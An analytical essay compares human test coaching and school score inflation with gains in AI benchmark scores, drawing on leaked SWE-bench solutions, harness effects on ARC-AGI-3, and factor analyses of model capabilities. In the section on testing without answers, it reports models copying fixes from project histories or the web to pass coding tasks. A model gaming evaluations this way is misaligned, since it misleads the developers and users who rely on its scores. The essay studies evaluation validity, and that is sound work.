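Some psychologists hoped to avoid this problem by training a basic ability that many tasks need, rather than teaching the rules of one test. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, was the obvious candidate because people with good working memory tend to do well on reasoning tests. If limited working memory restricts how well people reason, enlarging it should improve reasoning of every kind.

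Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that adults who trained on a working-memory task did better afterwards on matrix puzzles, which they had not practised. They trained for between 8 and 19 days on the dual n-back. In this task, they saw squares appear in different positions while hearing a series of letters, and had to respond when a position or a letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The task became harder as they improved. Those who trained for longer gained more on the puzzles.

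The comparison group, however, had taken the reasoning tests twice with no training in between. People who have spent weeks on brain training may expect to do better and may try harder, whether or not the training has worked. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training*, therefore gave one comparison group a different task to practise for the same number of sessions. The n-back group became much better at the n-back but improved no more than the others on a varied set of intelligence tests.

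Meta-analyses differ somewhat on whether working-memory training improves reasoning. Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or nearly four IQ points, on tests of fluid reasoning. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications, covering working-memory training of all kinds. They found that people improved on tasks like those they had practised, but found no convincing improvement in reasoning or school subjects when the comparison group had also done some training.

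The broader analysis is more persuasive because it relies on the comparisons in which expectation and effort were most nearly equal. A small benefit to reasoning remains possible. The result also illustrates Flynn's point about the sprint and the high jump, since working memory and reasoning correlate strongly between people, yet practice that improves scores on memory tasks does little for reasoning. The practice may not even enlarge working memory, because people can also improve at the n-back by finding methods that work only for that task.

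### Score inflation in schools

Schools provide the largest experiment in test preparation. When officials judge a school by its pupils' results on one test, teachers have good reason to concentrate on what that test usually covers. Scores normally rise in the following years. Researchers use the term "score inflation" for any part of that rise that exceeds pupils' improvement in the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure.

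Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied whether gains carried over to other tests in a large American school district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. In 1987 the district replaced the commercial achievement test it had used until 1986 with a competing one, and third graders' average mathematics result fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years, results returned to about their earlier level.

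The district's own records were consistent with a real recovery. To check, the researchers gave the old test, which teachers no longer prepared pupils for, to a sample of third-grade classes in 1990. These pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than the district's third graders had in 1986. Scores on the old test had fallen by a similar amount to the rise on the new one. Teachers had prepared their pupils for a different test, and there was little sign that the pupils knew more mathematics.

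Average scores on the test that teachers prepare for can rise because pupils know more or because of an intercept shift, meaning that pupils with the same knowledge score higher. A second test that covers the same subject in a different way separates these causes. Practising the first test's question types should do little for scores on the second, so a gain there mostly reflects knowledge. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on the targeted test and by 0.1 on the other. If both depend equally on pupils' knowledge of the subject, only about a fifth of the gain has carried over.

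*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on Texas's own test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Texas held schools responsible for results on the state test, and scores rose so quickly in the 1990s that many people spoke of a miracle. Schools had little reason to prepare for the national test because it gives no results for individual schools. Gains on the state test were several times as large as gains on the national one. The gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils was closing on the state test but growing slightly on the national test. Inflated scores can therefore mislead people about which groups are catching up as well as about the average.

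Some of the Texas gain carried over to the national test, where the state's fourth graders improved more in mathematics than fourth graders nationwide. But in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved about as much as other states did. The state's own test scores rose in all three, so they could not have shown this difference.

The comparison depends on choosing a suitable second test. If it is too similar to the targeted test, pupils can use the same tricks on both, and some of the inflation will look like learning. If it covers different topics, it will miss some real gains, such as those on topics that a state may have good reasons to teach but the national test leaves out. Pupils may also make less effort when nothing depends on the result. Researchers can check this by giving some classes a fresh version of the targeted test under the same low-pressure conditions.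 If scores on the fresh version stay high while scores on the second test are low, lack of effort cannot be the main reason for the difference.

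## The case that new training methods work like coaching

AI developers are in much the same position as the schools in Texas. Customers, investors and journalists compare models by their benchmark scores, and the developers who want higher scores also decide what the models train on. A sceptic would therefore expect a new training method to work like test preparation, raising scores a lot on tasks that resemble the training and much less on other tasks.

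### Training and testing on checkable tasks

Large-scale reinforcement learning needs a program that can distinguish a model's successes from its failures, so developers favour fields such as mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers can have a model write many mathematics problems, then keep only those with verified answers to train later models. They also build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which a model earns rewards for what it achieves.

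Benchmarks need automatic scoring too, so a typical benchmark task looks like a typical training task. Unlike most paid work, it comes with a complete description, requires no negotiation with colleagues or customers, and ends in something a program can mark. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay on forecasting AI progress, acknowledges that its own test suite has this limitation and advises caution in extrapolating from it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between tidy and messy tasks as one of the four main open questions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

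This overlap makes the coaching explanation harder to dismiss. If a new method raised scores on only one benchmark, that would suggest preparation for that benchmark. But a method that taught models to handle checkable tasks in general, for instance by guessing what an automatic marker checks for, would raise scores on nearly every benchmark at once. This would look like a rise in the general capability factor because the whole battery consists of checkable tasks. Similarly, a battery made up mostly of vocabulary tests produces a largely verbal g.

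Developers can also aim at particular benchmarks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine an engineer whose robot is supposed to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer assumes that only handball and badminton will matter and optimises for those, and the robot fails at polo. AI companies have an obvious incentive to do something similar. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives three near-perfect benchmark scores in its opening lines. But there is little public evidence of how often developers choose training tasks to match a benchmark, because they seldom publish lists of their training tasks.

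### Human mechanisms and their counterparts in AI

Critics have sometimes likened AI benchmarks to IQ tests that people have practised, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares training on test problems to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. These comparisons are about benchmarks in general, and nobody seems to have developed one in detail for a change of training method. The parallels in the table therefore combine findings about people with separate findings about models and are not an established theory.

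| What raises people's scores | Counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the same test again | Test questions or solutions leak into the training data | People seldom learn the right answers at a first sitting, but a model may train on the answers themselves |
| Learning a type of question, such as the rules of Raven's | Reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the benchmark | The training may cover so many tasks that it is closer to schooling |
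| Growing up in a changed culture | Pretraining on a different collection of text | Nobody changed the culture to raise IQ scores, but developers can choose data to raise benchmark scores |

Leaked test questions probably distort a model's score on those questions more than retaking a test distorts a person's score, because a model may reproduce a published solution word for word, while people only half-remember a puzzle. But a memorised solution helps little with different questions, and people who retake a test also benefit from knowing what kind of task to expect.

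Reinforcement learning on similar tasks poses the same problem that Armstrong and Woodley found with Raven's, where people may learn particular rules or get better at looking for rules. A model that trains on thousands of software repairs could learn the conventions of a few well-known projects, or it could learn to trace faults in unfamiliar code. Both would raise its score on a benchmark drawn from those projects, but only the second would help a company with its own software. We can't tell which the model learned from the amount of training alone, just as we can't tell what kind of skill students gained from an SAT course by knowing that it lasted 250 hours.

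Changing the pretraining data is like changing the culture in that it affects everything the model learns from. If the new data contains many more worked solutions, the model may become more inclined to reason in steps, as Flynn thought children had become more inclined to classify. But developers can adjust the data in response to benchmark scores, and to that extent the process is closer to teaching to the test than to the Flynn effect.

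Psychologists could assume that nobody becomes much more intelligent in the month between two sittings of a test, so retest gains had to come from something else. The analogy with AI models also fails here, because a new model may be larger than its predecessor and have trained for longer on more data. A real rise in capability is then an ordinary explanation for higher scores, so the coaching account needs direct evidence that scores overstate what models can do.

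### Leaked solutions and faulty tests

Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence of this kind. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's bug report and the code from before the project's developers fixed the bug. It must fix the bug without seeing the automatic tests used to check the fix. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by asking experts to filter an older set of problems, and announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

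OpenAI looked for leaks by using GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each problem and its official solution, and could vary its questions over 15 turns to draw out details. When a model revealed a lot, a separate judge model checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer. All three models reproduced the official solution or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce both from a problem's ID alone.

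This shows that problems had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI reports, without giving a figure, that models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, and concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. It bases this conclusion partly on faults in the tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests require a function name that the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

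Faults like this lower scores, so on their own they can't exaggerate progress. But they give an advantage to a model that has seen the official solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an option missing from the description, yet the model's written reasoning included that option and roughly when the project had introduced it, apparently from the project's published release notes.

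The audited problems were the ones o3 found hardest, so the fault rate among all 500 is lower than 59.4 per cent unless the easier problems are just as bad. If the others are sound, about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description, and a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than that gain. Leaks could easily have caused the improvement so close to the ceiling, but these numbers don't prove it because they may come from different models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

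OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It seemed less prone to leaks, since no model could write out a complete official solution. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), while software engineers identified 249 (34.1 per cent).

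Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the fault that the engineers most often identified was tests that check too little, which lets an incomplete repair pass. About a quarter of all tasks have other faults, which tend to make correct work fail. A model that relied only on the descriptions should therefore score at most about 75 per cent, unless it passed some of those tasks by luck. The score of 80.3 per cent suggests that some passes came from lucky guesses or from knowledge that the model wasn't supposed to have.

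Scores on SWE-Bench Pro started low and climbed quickly, as they did when the American school district changed its mathematics test. But the district's two tests were of a similar standard, while SWE-Bench Pro was designed to be harder than the earlier benchmark, so its low initial scores don't show that earlier gains weren't real. Much of the later rise could also be real improvement, unless models had found a way to get the answers.

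### Testing again without the answers

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Copying those solutions is more like finding the answer key during an exam than being coached beforehand.

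According to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63 per cent of the tasks it passed, either in those records or on the web. When they removed the records and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Cursor has a competing model, but that model's score fell by a similar amount.

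So the model had looked up the answer for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. By this measure, about a sixth of the score was inflation. The share was far larger in the school district, where almost none of the gain carried over to the old test. But the model's true share could be higher, because removing the records doesn't undo anything it had already learned from leaked solutions in training.

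Fresh problems of the same kind are a better check on leaks into training data than on coaching, because a model that never saw the answers can still benefit from practice at that type of question. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, changed the names and numbers in a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time scored 1 to 9 percentage points lower on the altered versions. When the researchers also added irrelevant details, scores fell by as much as 65 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, lost 17 points. This is only one outdated model, but its result doesn't support the idea that the newer training method made models depend more on a familiar format.

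### One model with two scores

A benchmark score can also rise a long way without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and they score more if they need few moves compared with human players. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model with two versions of the software that connects it to the games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lists the results by how much reasoning the testers told the model to do.

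| Reasoning effort | Score with the standard set-up (%) | Score with the set-up using OpenAI's features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history of the game when it gets too long. These features mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With them, Astra scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than its best result without them.

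OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official software and 38.3 per cent with the two features switched on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI trains its models with both features and includes both in its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard set-up without company-specific features. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, while OpenAI's is closer to what its customers get.

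The two results for Astra are an unusually clear case of an intercept shift. The model is the same, so its underlying ability is too, but its best score differs by 37 points. Nobody coached it between the two results, so a closer human parallel is the PISA reasoning test, which pupils took on paper in 2012 and on a computer afterwards. In both cases, a new set-up can distort comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that TNW had itself published those figures without mentioning that the set-ups differed.

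Of that apparent gain of 92 points, 37 came from the set-up. The other 55 came from the change of model, which raised the score with the standard set-up from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. If coaching explains that rise, it must have taken some other form, such as training on similar games. That is possible, since 25 of the games are public, but remains a conjecture. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes practical work difficult.

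### Benchmark scores and practical results

If benchmark gains reflect broad improvement, performance outside the benchmarks should improve too. Flynn looked at school results and daily life for signs of the rise in IQ scores, and researchers have begun to look for similar signs with AI.

Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on two earlier ARC benchmarks with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. Models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily get higher ratings. This is a reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of general usefulness, but it is weak evidence that new training methods work like coaching. People may prefer an answer for its style, and models can rank differently on two measures even if their gains on both are real.

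Better data on practical results come from software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread as widely. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more batches of code changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps grew moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them.

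This resembles the Texas schools, where gains were large on the state test and much smaller on a test that mattered less to teachers. But the study did not examine benchmark scores, and its authors attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when to publish it. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In an invented case with a single stage of production, where code and human effort start out equally important, multiplying the amount of code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same would raise output by only 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

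With bottlenecks this tight, even a large, real improvement in AI coding would produce only a small rise in releases. The gains in coding activity grew with each generation of tools, from 40 to 140 to 180 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that these gains followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models did help with everyday work. Customers may need time to discover new products, which would delay any rise in app use.

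The bottleneck explanation doesn't fully rebut the coaching account, because how much review code needs depends partly on its quality. If AI tools write code that passes automatic tests but is hard to maintain or does the wrong thing, people will take longer to check it and will publish less of it. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so they cannot tell how much of the bottleneck comes from flaws that benchmarks miss. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

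AI agents' performance on AI companies' own research tasks is a more direct test, since nobody designed those tasks as a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between January and July the company's agents generally became more successful at tasks its researchers gave them, across several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

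Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical of these data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reports his argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process and that overall progress shows no sign of accelerating. He is disputing the prediction that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, so his argument can hold even if benchmark gains reflect real improvements in ability.

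The rising success rates are evidence against the gain being purely like coaching, but the measurements have limits. An AI system estimated both how difficult each task was and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed much of the messiest work. However, researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

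Noahpinion also quotes a recent report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The guess relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of capability. If it is roughly right, the gains are already useful in at least one demanding kind of work. But AI research involves a lot of code, which is easy to check. If the new training methods work like coaching, this is one of the kinds of work where scores should overstate ability least.

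## The case that new training methods raise broad capability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on very different ones, and some of the mathematics problems used to test them are hard to prepare for. Both facts suggest that new training methods raise broad capability, since methods that worked only like coaching would help little on tasks unlike those in training. Coaching may also be a poor comparison, because training gives a model its abilities in the first place.

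### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers began to look for general factors in language models in 2023. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The scores correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors described them better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). The three factors correlated with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them. But 29 models are few for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual measures.

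Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removing near-copies until 591 remained. They compared these on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, while people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Part of this gap may be because models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which makes their scores very reliable. The tests also used only text and so covered a narrower range than a good human battery.

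Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the correlations to condense each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers, from which they predicted its performance on other tasks, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, the predictions extended to agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Coaching alone would not easily explain this, since a score that reflected only preparation for one test would predict little about other tasks.

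These three studies are now mainly of historical interest, because most or all of their models came before reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Studies from 2026 include these models and still find one dominant factor. Zhu used 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard, counting one model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models from the same leaderboard, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative work. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used published scores from 2023 onwards. The methods differ somewhat, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

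| Study | Models | Tests | Share of score differences due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's study imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and tasks that require several software tools. Scores on these four correlated with scores on academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, and the four did not form a separate factor. Models that do well on exam questions therefore tend to do well on imitations of office work.

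A strong general factor can also mean that the benchmarks are too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion because all ten of its benchmarks had high loadings on the factor. Creative tasks add some variety, and the factor that *AGC-Bench* found remained after its researchers controlled for abstract reasoning. Creative ability in models therefore seems partly separate from reasoning, so training that improves reasoning may not improve creative work as much.

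Zhu also checked how much a single factor leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either one general factor or three factors. With the statistical methods that predicted best, three factors reduced the error on the work-like benchmarks by an amount equal to about 4 per cent of the differences between models. With another family of methods, one factor did better. So a single number captures most of what these benchmarks have in common but probably misses something.

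### What the general factor might reflect

Two skills can correlate without any general ability behind them. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Size and release date could produce similar correlations among AI models.

Kearns examined the role of model size across 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared, and Kearns argues that it is a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. But size explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as in human test scores.

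Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities. Three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, and he concludes that the dominant factor was illusory. But the new analysis also rescaled the scores, stretching out differences near the top and bottom of each test. A version with rescaled scores but no information about size gave almost the same three factors, so the rescaling, rather than the control for size, seems to have split the dominant factor. His method also allows factors to correlate, so the three may still share a general factor.

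Even if the factor is closely linked to model size, it could still measure something real, because larger models may be more capable at most things. But gains from larger models would then be weak evidence about gains from new training methods. In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models scored higher on all three abilities, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated at +0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling. Few users would mind the lower language modelling scores, since they want answers, not continuations of their text. These results suggest that a new training method can affect abilities less uniformly than size does, but the evidence is weak because the sample had only 29 models, many of them from the same few companies.

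Developers of leading models now seldom publish model sizes, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the dominant factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the common variation from about 75 to 60 per cent. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A strong general factor therefore exists even among models of similar age. The adjustment may also be too severe. Newer models score higher partly because they are better, and removing the effect of date removes that progress too.

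Neither adjustment accounts for differences in developers' budgets. A rich developer can prepare its models separately for mathematics, coding and reading, while a poorer one can afford less of each. Scores on the three would then correlate even if preparing for one did not improve the others, just as children from wealthy families might do well in every subject because their parents hire a tutor for each. Krakauer names two more sources of correlation that ordinary human testing lacks: developers train their models on much the same text, and they optimise them for known benchmarks.

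Psychologists can sample people from an existing population, but AI models have no fixed population, so researchers must decide whether to include old models, small ones and near-copies. A sample that ranges from weak early models to the latest ones will usually show a stronger general factor than a sample of leading models, because the weak models score poorly across benchmarks. A benchmark's loading on the general capability factor is therefore less stable than a subtest's g loading.

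Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to weaken. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven released in the following months, and 64 per cent among four released after reasoning models appeared. He interprets this as specialisation, much as some psychologists explain the falling correlations between people's subtest scores, but acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it. Some of the benchmarks had also become easy by then, and when most models score near the maximum, the small remaining differences correlate less. The much larger 2026 sample shows no sign that reasoning training has broken up the general factor.

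All of this evidence concerns differences between models, and those differences alone cannot show where a gain came from. Ilić and Gignac's factor describes models from before March 2024. Later models could have gained on the same 12 tests through the general factor or through intercept shifts. Zhu's factor shows that recent models still differ mainly along one dimension, but we would expect that whether the new methods had raised general capability or had added the same number of points to every reasoning model's mathematics score.

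### A single scale for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to measuring gains because it places old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, few of which suit every model, since a benchmark that challenged the models of 2022 is usually too easy for those of 2026. The index therefore borrows from item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different examinations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the approach, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale. A third quantity, the slope, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability:

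expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function S converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, following an S-shaped curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent and one at 150 about 88 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning a capability of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

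The formula resembles the factor model, with the slope corresponding to the loading and the difficulty to the intercept. It gives each benchmark the same slope and difficulty for every model, so it assumes measurement invariance without testing it. If a new method improved only mathematics, the formula would still give the model a somewhat higher estimate of general capability. The model would then do better than predicted on mathematics and worse than predicted on the other benchmarks. A rise in the index therefore shows that scores have risen on average, after allowing for difficulty, but not that they have risen on every benchmark.

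That average has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest index value any model had reached between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024 fit the record better than a single line. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 a year afterwards. Only 17 models set a new record, so the date is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

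OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, just after that interval ends. Taken literally, the estimate puts the acceleration before reasoning models reached the public. But developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning by then, and two straight lines describe gradual change only crudely. The timing therefore doesn't rule out reasoning training as the main cause, though it doesn't strongly favour that explanation.

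Comparing types of model gives better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. But developers also let the newer models use more computation while answering, and may have put more of their money and best researchers into reasoning models.

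A cleaner comparison uses two models with the same pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the pretrained model behind its V3. In Epoch AI's table, R1 scores 139.3 and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. That gap equals about two months of progress at the rate since April 2024. It may understate the effect of the further training, because DeepSeek had improved V3 by March 2025. The table also gives METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. The original V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had one of 27, again with overlapping ranges. The further training seems to have helped, but this pair alone cannot account for an acceleration as large as the one in the index.

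Progress accelerated on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Epoch AI points out that all three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, continued at a steady pace. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, an unusual set-up that developers have had less reason to train for.

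WeirdML serves a similar purpose to the national test in the Texas comparison. Its steady progress suggests that some of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of task that developers train on. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too short to show a change of pace. The steady progress also means that newer models kept improving on tasks that were not the focus of training.

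### Problems that are hard to coach

Results in mathematics make it harder to explain the gains as test preparation. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Early models solved only a few of these.

Epoch AI's combined mathematics score, which rose faster with reasoning models, includes FrontierMath and its Tier 4 problems. It also includes easier competition problems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came on the hardest ones.

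A coach can teach a pupil to eliminate unlikely options in a multiple-choice test, but no comparable trick solves a research-level problem. A model might learn methods that work on many such problems, but mathematicians learn these methods too. Preparation at this level, like a 250-hour SAT course, is hard to distinguish from learning the subject. Leaks remain a possible concern, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and answers, although Epoch AI kept some back.

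Open problems largely remove the concern that a model has memorised the answers, because nobody had found them. FrontierMath includes a set of open problems contributed by working mathematicians, and a website catalogues the many questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which are still unsolved. The main risk is that the compilers overlooked a paper containing a solution, which a model could have seen in its training data. A correct new proof is therefore strong evidence of real mathematical ability. But it is hard to tell from one proof how much ability it required, since Erdős's problems vary greatly in difficulty and some have stayed open mainly because few people tried them.

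Success on such problems is stronger evidence that a gain is real than that it is broad. Reinforcement learning should work best in mathematics, because answers are easy to check. A model could become an excellent mathematician this way without getting better at advising a patient or managing a project. This would resemble the uneven gains that Flynn considered real and valuable.

### Training a model and coaching a person

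A coaching course adds a little to a mind already formed by years of development. A 40-hour course is about a third of one per cent of the class time in 12 years of school, at 1,000 hours a year. Training after the pretraining stage can be a far larger share of a model's total training. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 18 per cent of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning used between 10 and 100 per cent as much computation as pretraining.

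Computation is not the same as hours of study, but 18 per cent of a 12-year education would be about two years. By that comparison, reinforcement learning looks more like extra schooling than coaching. Schooling seems to benefit every broad category of ability, though apparently by improving particular skills rather than g.

Training may also be able to change more in models than in people. Working-memory training improved people's performance on the practised task but did little for their reasoning, possibly because biology limits some basic human capacities and practice can only teach people to use them better. A model's abilities, by contrast, come from training, though its design also limits them. Training can alter all of a model's parameters, and the same ones that store facts about history also help it solve equations. A better pretraining method could therefore raise almost every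 ability at once, as increasing model size seems to have done.

Reinforcement learning could produce broad gains only by improving something that different tasks share. A model that practises mathematics may learn to break a problem into steps, check intermediate results and try another approach when the first one fails. These habits should also help with a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, just as greater sensitivity to rules would help people on many kinds of test. But they may help less where a model cannot tell whether a step was correct. Evidence that these habits help models outside mathematics and programming is still limited, and results on WeirdML suggest that the benefit may be uneven even within programming.

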